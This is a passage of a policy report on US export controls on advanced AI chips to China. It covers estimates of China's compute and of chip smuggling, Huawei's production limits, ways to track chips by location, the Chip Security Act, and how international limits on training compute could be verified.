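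To sell H200s to China, an exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any American orders and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also raised tariffs on chips with the same performance, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

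### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, because the chips never entered China and belonged to someone else. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license. BIS reviews applications case by case.

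The BIS rule on remote access to GPUs sets a threshold of 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP), counting linked data centers as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that threshold. Running for 100 days at 40% utilization, they could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rule therefore leaves room for small customers but not for anyone training a large model.

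Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The exemption could be a large gap, because the same chips can train language models and BIS would have to find out what the chips are being used for.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

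BIS can change an interim rule quickly, as the history of the H20 suggests. Congress is considering several bills that would be harder to reverse. The Remote Access Security Act deals with rented compute, and the AI OVERWATCH and SCALE Acts would also narrow Chinese companies' legal access to American chips. The MATCH and STOP Shells Acts target the diversion of chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are.

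### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. The table adds up ChinaTalk's median estimates one source at a time and compares each running total with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Source added | Running total, million H100e | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
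| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.5 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 1.2 | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips | 1.4 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 1.8 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 14% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% because it leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under their owners. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% figure is close to the table's 9% for chips inside China.

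ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and rented chips are the least certain part. A companion ChinaTalk article, based on how much compute China's models need, also arrived at 2.8 million, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit.

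Even the 1.8 million H100e inside China are more than six times the number needed to match GPT-6 Astra's training in 100 days. The shortage therefore limits experiments and service to customers more than it limits a single large training run. But the chips belong to many companies and are spread over many sites.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated its power from its cooling equipment and assumed that it contained whichever chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier. The estimated capacity was 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest American site, but Colossus 2 has since grown and the share is now about 5%. At 40% utilization, Horinger would need about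 11 months to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

How much the controls have reduced China's supply depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank IFP. At that share, China would have bought 3.4 million of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Chinese companies legally bought about 0.4 million and obtained perhaps another 0.5 million through smugglers, which leaves a shortfall of some 2.5 million. This estimate is probably too high, because American spending on AI grew so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway. Chinese companies have also made up part of the shortfall by renting chips abroad and buying from Huawei.

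### What Huawei can produce

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together these chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

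Export controls on chipmaking machines explain much of the difference in computing power between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

The number of chips Huawei can make depends mainly on memory. Half of this year's production uses a slower kind that Chinese firms can make in quantity. Another 430,000 chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI assumes that this supply will run out in 2026. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had no other source, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times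 China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

This forecast could still be too low. In October 2025, the highest forecast IFP cited for Huawei's 2026 output worked out at roughly 600,000 H100e, about a third less than Epoch AI now expects.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to produce a median estimate of 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

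One estimate of chip smuggling starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in all. The analysts reduce this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scale it up to include undiscovered cases. They assume that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Their median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

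The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the analysts assume 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They add an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers and arrive at a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, which changes the first result by a factor of eight. Two cases, both unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate, account for about 90% of the diverted computing power on its list. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other rests on press reports about chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

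Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk used that figure in its total of 452,000 H100e for both years, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 from CNAS. When the Supermicro indictment became public, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Part of the difference may come from how the two countries classify goods, but Malaysia is only one route, so a total of several hundred thousand H100e is believable.

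Nvidia said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, contradicted this. Nvidia's claim is now very hard to defend, since one case has ended in a plea deal covering nearly 1,800 H100s. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

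### Signs of a shortage

IFP reports that Chinese technology companies have repeatedly called the lack of chips their greatest obstacle. The companies have reasons to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses a weak model and supports the case for looser rules. The prices of smuggled servers are better evidence of a shortage. They can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they had a good alternative.

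Huawei's behavior also suggests a shortage. In 2025 one of its executives claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home.

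The best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed models. A gap this small is consistent with a serious shortage of compute, because a developer that follows others needs much less compute than the leader did. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth of the leader's training compute. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls threefold a year, the developer catches up in about 18 months. At tenfold a year it takes about 8 months, and at MIRI's rate of 60-fold, less than 5. The small gap therefore doesn't prove that the controls have failed, and it can't show how large the gap would have been without them.

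A shortage might be more visible in how many people Chinese companies can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But lower prices or weaker demand could also explain the gap.

### The argument over selling more

Supporters of the controls emphasize the total amount of compute on each side. In October 2025 IFP compared how much new compute the United States and China would acquire in 2026 under different policies on the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's best model at half the price.

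| Policy | American advantage |
|---|---|
| No sales to China and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No sales, but smugglers get 4% of American chips | 11 to 12 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's chips | About 4 times |
| China buys B30As and similar chips from all American firms, most aggressive case | China leads by 1.1 times |

Smuggling 4% of the chips would remove more than half of the American advantage, so enforcement matters almost as much as the sales policy. Legal sales could also be very large. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. They would also more than double the compute that China can use, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of that total.

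Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell its chips to Chinese companies. The main argument for allowing this is that these companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips and eventually compete abroad. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips will also write software for them, which could help Huawei fix one of its biggest weaknesses, unreliable software.

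Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to be used for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. The Chinese firm Iluvatar CoreX has published tests in which its new chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

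IFP replies that Huawei already can't meet demand, so sales by Nvidia would add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. The Chinese government can also guarantee that Huawei has customers by limiting imports, as it did with the H20. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, similarly conclude that selling H200s would ease China's shortage without changing its effort to replace American chips.

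For the next two or three years, supporters of the controls have the better argument, because shortages of memory and chipmaking machines limit Huawei's output far more than a lack of buyers does. The controls on chip sales therefore depend on the controls on memory and machines. If Chinese firms could make enough memory and better processors, refusing to sell them H200s would mainly help Huawei. Nvidia's argument about software is stronger over the longer term. Programmers who have spent years adapting their work to Huawei's chips may not come back, and nobody has a good estimate of how many would have switched anyway under pressure from Beijing.

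### Separating the controls from other causes

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because much else happened at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, and demand for chips rose everywhere. Companies that expect a new rule can also stock up beforehand. The Chinese government has restrictions of its own. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its quarter ending July 2025, but low sales after that could be due to either government.

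A researcher could begin by tracking the monthly price of buying or renting the same chip in China and elsewhere. If the controls are effective, the price gap should widen after each tightening and narrow after each relaxation. Epoch AI noticed something similar in July 2025, when demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the US government allowed H20 sales again.

The next step would be to find out how much compute each Chinese developer uses and where it comes from. The researcher could then compare these developers with others that have similar budgets but can buy any chip, perhaps in Europe. The comparison should cover the size of training runs, the number of experiments, the capacity to serve customers and the quality of the best model. It should also account for distillation, since a developer that trains its model on an American model's answers can get good results despite a shortage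 of compute.

To measure how much the ban on chip sales has spurred Chinese chipmaking, a researcher would need to know what production Huawei and SMIC had planned before October 2022. Comparing those plans with actual output would still combine two opposite effects, because the ban gives Huawei more customers while the controls on machines and memory limit what it can make for them.

The rule on rented chips is unusually easy to test because some Chinese developers depend heavily on data centers abroad, while others mostly use chips in China. If the rule works, the first group should release models more slowly or raise prices more than the second after February 2027, unless BIS grants licenses to most of the first group. But outsiders don't know which developers are in which group. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies,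 none would answer.

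## Tracking where chips are and what they are used for

Once an AI chip leaves the factory, BIS has no reliable way to know where it ends up. The chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and any of them can divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Even a chip that stays in the right building can be used by a customer who wasn't allowed to buy it. To enforce the export rules, BIS has to find out where a chip is, who is using it and sometimes what for.

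### Locating a chip by timing its signals

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A server can use this to limit how far away a chip can be:

1. The server, at a known and secure location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from this chip's key.
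4. The server multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of light and halves the result:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a server receives the chip's signed reply one millisecond after sending a request, the chip is at most 150 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the limit looser, but the chip still can't be beyond it. With several servers, each limit defines a circle around a server, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

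Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore describes the method as much harder to fool than GPS. The method is less precise than GPS, but precise enough for most export controls.

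Verifying a chip's location by its response time is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in about a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is in China, since the network may be busy. A chip that is offline doesn't respond at all, whether it is in China, in storage or broken. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key can also have a machine in Singapore respond for the chip while it is in Shenzhen.

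### How the alternatives compare

Three researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center for technology policy, assessed the options in 2026. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that they compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and signal timing were all four.

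**Inventory software** is cheap and already exists. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This helps an honest owner find missing chips, but a smuggler who controls the computers that send the reports may be able to falsify them.

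**Physical inspections** don't depend on the owner's software. An inspector can pick chips at random from the list of those that should be at a site and ask to see them. If a tenth of the chips are missing, checking 22 gives a 90% chance of noticing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector has to check about 230 for the same chance. But the result holds only for that day, and BIS has few people to send.

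The CSET researchers compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This result is unlikely to depend on a particular price or smuggling rate, though an error in the underlying model would affect every scenario. Feldgoise warned that signal timing has serious limitations. Somebody still has to visit the site to find out why a chip didn't respond. Signal timing would also force smugglers to spend money on evading it, but he thought nobody could know how many this would deter.

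American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can reveal a smuggling route, but only until someone unpacks the shipment.

The chip industry disputes that signal timing is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't comment. IAPS had already concluded that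 developers could soon build a version entirely in software at fairly low cost. The method hasn't been tested at large scale, which is a reason to start with a trial, but there is little evidence that it can't work.

### The Chip Security Act

Since May 2025, Congress has been considering a bill that would require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In June, the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

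Under the June version, any AI chip made for data centers would need a "chip security mechanism" when a company exports it or transfers it abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has diverted the chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo. It could consist of on-site audits, signal timing, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department could also accept any other method it finds reliable.

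| Deadline after enactment | Commerce Department's task | Date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed | December 2028 |
| 2 years after that assessment | Require them, if it chooses to | December 2030 |

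Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and decide whether to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. The June version also weakened two requirements from the March version. Commerce no longer had to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable", only verification consistent with its own recommendations, and reporting chips that failed a check became optional instead of mandatory.

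*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticized the March version's long deadlines. That version allowed a year for the first mechanisms, while the original bill allowed 180 days and would have obliged Commerce to require stronger ones later if it found them appropriate. At the smuggling rate that Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025, about 115,000 chips would be smuggled during the extra six months, though checks would have caught only some of them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

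Rehman also objected that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. Owners who know the date of a visit can borrow chips to fill the gaps or move evidence elsewhere, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at short notice. Rehman, who has no legal training, acknowledged that "periodic" doesn't rule out random dates. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without changing the bill.

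The bill also does little about chips already abroad. They would need a mechanism only if someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country, which smugglers won't report. American buyers wouldn't need a mechanism.

On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), and the House could vote within days. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so some form of tracking will probably become law. The June deadlines may still change, since negotiators softened at least one other chip measure.

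### Who is using the chips

A chip's location doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Distinguishing these cases requires the data center's records.

Cloud providers can check customers much as banks do. The provider asks for documents that prove a customer's legal name and address, traces the customer's owners up to the ultimate parent company, and compares the names with government lists. It repeats the check when the customer changes owners or suddenly rents far more chips. Resellers make these checks harder because the provider may know only the reseller.

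In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty was based on the October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked while the rule was still a proposal. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, which stayed in force, so Commerce could still have required them.

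The duties now in force come from the export rules. For example, Chinese buyers of H200s must screen their remote users. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also gives exporters a reason to ask about a data center's customers. That rule depends on what the exporter knows, but knowledge in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't escape the rule by deliberately not asking.

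A Chinese company could still get around the rule by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated sites, staying below the threshold of about 760 per data center. It would struggle to combine all 7,000 for one training run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve customers. Each provider would see only its own rental, so catching this would require a regulator that collects reports from all of them. The company could also rent through a shell company that hides its parent.

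Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. That would write into law a requirement much like the interim rule's.

### What a provider can infer about the work

A cloud provider can learn a lot about how a customer uses its chips without reading any of the customer's data.

The length of a rental limits how much training a customer can do. A customer with 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even in an 8-bit format at full speed. That is too little to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the provider can rule that out without further evidence. A customer with 30,000 H100s for 90 days could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, which is close to the American states' threshold. The provider can't tell from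 the bill whether the customer did one such run or a thousand small experiments.

**Power draw** can help distinguish training from inference. During a large training run, thousands of chips work at nearly full power, then pause together to exchange updates or save the model. Meta reported that such pauses made its Llama 3 cluster's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Chips that answer people's questions have less work at night. But agents and generating synthetic data can keep chips busy around the clock, and newer servers smooth out the jumps in power use to protect the electricity grid.

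Network traffic is harder to disguise. Chips in a training cluster must keep exchanging updates for the whole model, and a provider that runs the network can measure this traffic even if the customer encrypts it. Inference uses smaller groups of chips that exchange little with one another and send answers to users outside. Reinforcement learning falls in between because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks.

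Combining these measurements should usually be enough to identify a large pretraining run by a customer who isn't trying to hide it. But they don't show what the model is learning. A model trained on protein sequences can produce the same traffic as one trained on novels, so a provider can't tell whether the result will be dangerous. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems creates a similar problem. Recommenders often rely on huge lookup tables, so their chips do more memory access and less arithmetic, but a customer could run one on part of a cluster and train a language model on the rest. To be certain what the cluster is running, the provider would need the customer's code or a way to verify it through the chips.

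### Chips that report or limit their own work

Attestation is the most developed of these ideas. A chip uses its secret key to sign a description of its firmware and settings, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the chip is genuine and hasn't been modified. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, as part of a mode that protects customers' data from the cloud provider. But the signed description doesn't show which model the chip trained or for how long.

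In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check what chips are used for. Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory, and the developer would keep its training code, data and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would then take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, rerun only small parts of the training and check that the results matched, allowing for tiny differences in arithmetic between chips. A developer could hide a large run only by keeping its chips out of the sample or faking a consistent history. Nobody has used this method on a frontier model.

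Other designs would limit what a chip can do. One proposal is an expiring license, a signed message that lets a chip perform a certain number of operations before it needs a new license. A smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out, even if it never went online. Expiring licenses and the proposed limits on connections between chips both need new hardware to be secure, and companies don't yet sell AI chips built for either purpose.

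The main technical obstacle is that smugglers have physical access to the chips. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors weren't Nvidia's AI chips, but the attack shows how weak attestation can be against an owner with physical access. Attestation works better against a cloud customer who never touches the hardware than against a hostile government that owns it.

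Existing chips are a smaller obstacle than they seem. If every new chip had a secure mechanism and the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without the mechanism would provide only 16% of that compute after two years. Designing and testing the mechanism would probably take more than two years.

### Security, privacy and sales

Opponents object that any feature for governments could also let in hackers. They compare tracking with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave American officials a way to read people's messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that locating a chip doesn't involve decrypting anything. That is a good reply for signal timing, in which the chip only signs a random number, but it doesn't cover expiring licenses, because anyone who stole the regulator's key or blocked its messages could shut down a data center. The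 June version of the bill doesn't require a kill switch or any change to hardware, but it doesn't forbid Commerce to use other powers to demand them.

On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund says companies would keep the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June version lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Data center locations are hardly secret, but a list of who uses which chips would reveal business plans and be valuable to spies. Reports on workloads would be even more sensitive, because they could show when a company was about to finish a new model.

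The industry worries most about sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses whether tracking would damage global trust in American technology. Something like this has already happened in China, where the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip and mentioned American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China was already trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, so the episode shows little about how buyers elsewhere would react.

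Some of those buyers might even gain, because the bill tells Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A data center in Malaysia or the Gulf could get more chips in exchange for proving where they are. Commerce could also waive the requirements if untracked foreign chips became so common that the requirements unduly burdened American companies, other export powers couldn't solve the problem, and keeping the requirements would harm national security. Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China, so untracked foreign chips probably won't be that common for years.

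## Verifying a limit on compute between states

The United States can restrict its own chip exports without asking anyone. A limit on training would need China's agreement too, and neither government would hold back its developers without good evidence that the other was doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break that evidence down into four claims for inspectors to check:

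- The models and outputs that a country declares came from the computations it declares.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules, such as passing a safety test.
- Known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large number of chips scattered over small sites.

A country that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller uses would intrude on ordinary computers, and inspectors who rely on samples and estimates can't tell a small violation from an error.

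### Checking known data centers

Inspectors can check a known site by comparing the compute it used with the compute its operator declares. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e, and power meters suggest that they ran for 90 days at 40% utilization. They would have performed about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the operator declares training runs and customer service totaling only 2.5 × 10^26, the unexplained 6 × 10^25 is more than enough to train Llama 3.1 405B. The check requires accurate measurements, since a 5% error at this site would hide 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

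Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance without the others.

| Evidence | Works with existing chips? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Partly; insecure chips may need replacing | Designs that both sides can trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Proving from the traffic that only the declared work ran |
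| Power meters and other sensors | Yes | Tamper-proof enclosures, and trusted computers for rerunning samples |
| Whistleblower programs | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people are nearly ready. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could also immediately start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress on them.

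Network taps are probably the most promising addition to existing sites. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping a data center's connection to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside would cost 0.2% to 1.5%, and inspectors would probably have to sample it. For a gigawatt site costing $50 billion, that is under $5 million for the outside connection and $100 million to $750 million for the internal traffic.

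*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on a cluster's outside connection that would record the time and a short fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. A secret training run might send almost nothing out until it finished, so inspectors would also want power measurements.

### Finding the chips nobody declares

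None of these devices helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring existing hardware, does not cover secret data centers, which it describes as a very important problem whose solution will have to be more political than technical.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that enforcement would fail first with hidden chips. If monitoring fails at a known site, inspectors can cut its power. New chips come from so few factories that inspectors can follow each one from production. But chips that companies bought before the agreement could be anywhere, and they get harder to find as fewer are needed to violate it.

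Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalent chips (H100e). In 100 days at 40% utilization, a site of that size could perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

Sales records can fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller firms and unknown owners. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see, but at the start they wouldn't know who owned hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions.

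### Two proposals

The strictest detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress toward it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The agreement would therefore have to cover every country, with the United States and China in charge.

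*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries sign a deal in 2029, keep developing AI under joint supervision, pause in 2035 when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Critics of the plan feared mass surveillance.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
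| Existing chips | Any group of more than 16 H100e must be in a monitored facility | Nearly all move to sites that the other country audits |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory | Sold only to licensed customers |
| Existing models | May keep running | May keep running, and better ones follow |
| Research | Restricted where it advances general AI | Public |

The MIRI limits are very low. Training GPT-3 would be legal with approval, but training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the maximum of 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that maximum, so owners of small clusters couldn't realistically break the ban. But the same chips could pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, in 18 days, so many such small runs could happen where nobody is monitoring.

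A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 300 H100s for 100 days. That is far too few for satellites to find, so the agreement depends on sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Better algorithms would soon make even the 16-chip rule ineffective. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, 11 chips could do the work of those 300 after three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would verify the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for this. But these checks would be much less reliable than counting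 chips, because researchers need no building or power supply until they test an idea.

Plan A relies more on monitoring what the chips do. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centers and customer records would lead to others. The equipment to monitor the audited sites would take one to two years to develop. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost several billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

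Most of the chips that will exist in 2029 have not been made yet, so 98.5% is more plausible than it looks from today's records. But if the agreement came into force this year, the governments would have to do far better than Epoch AI's 78%.

### Could a secret project catch up?

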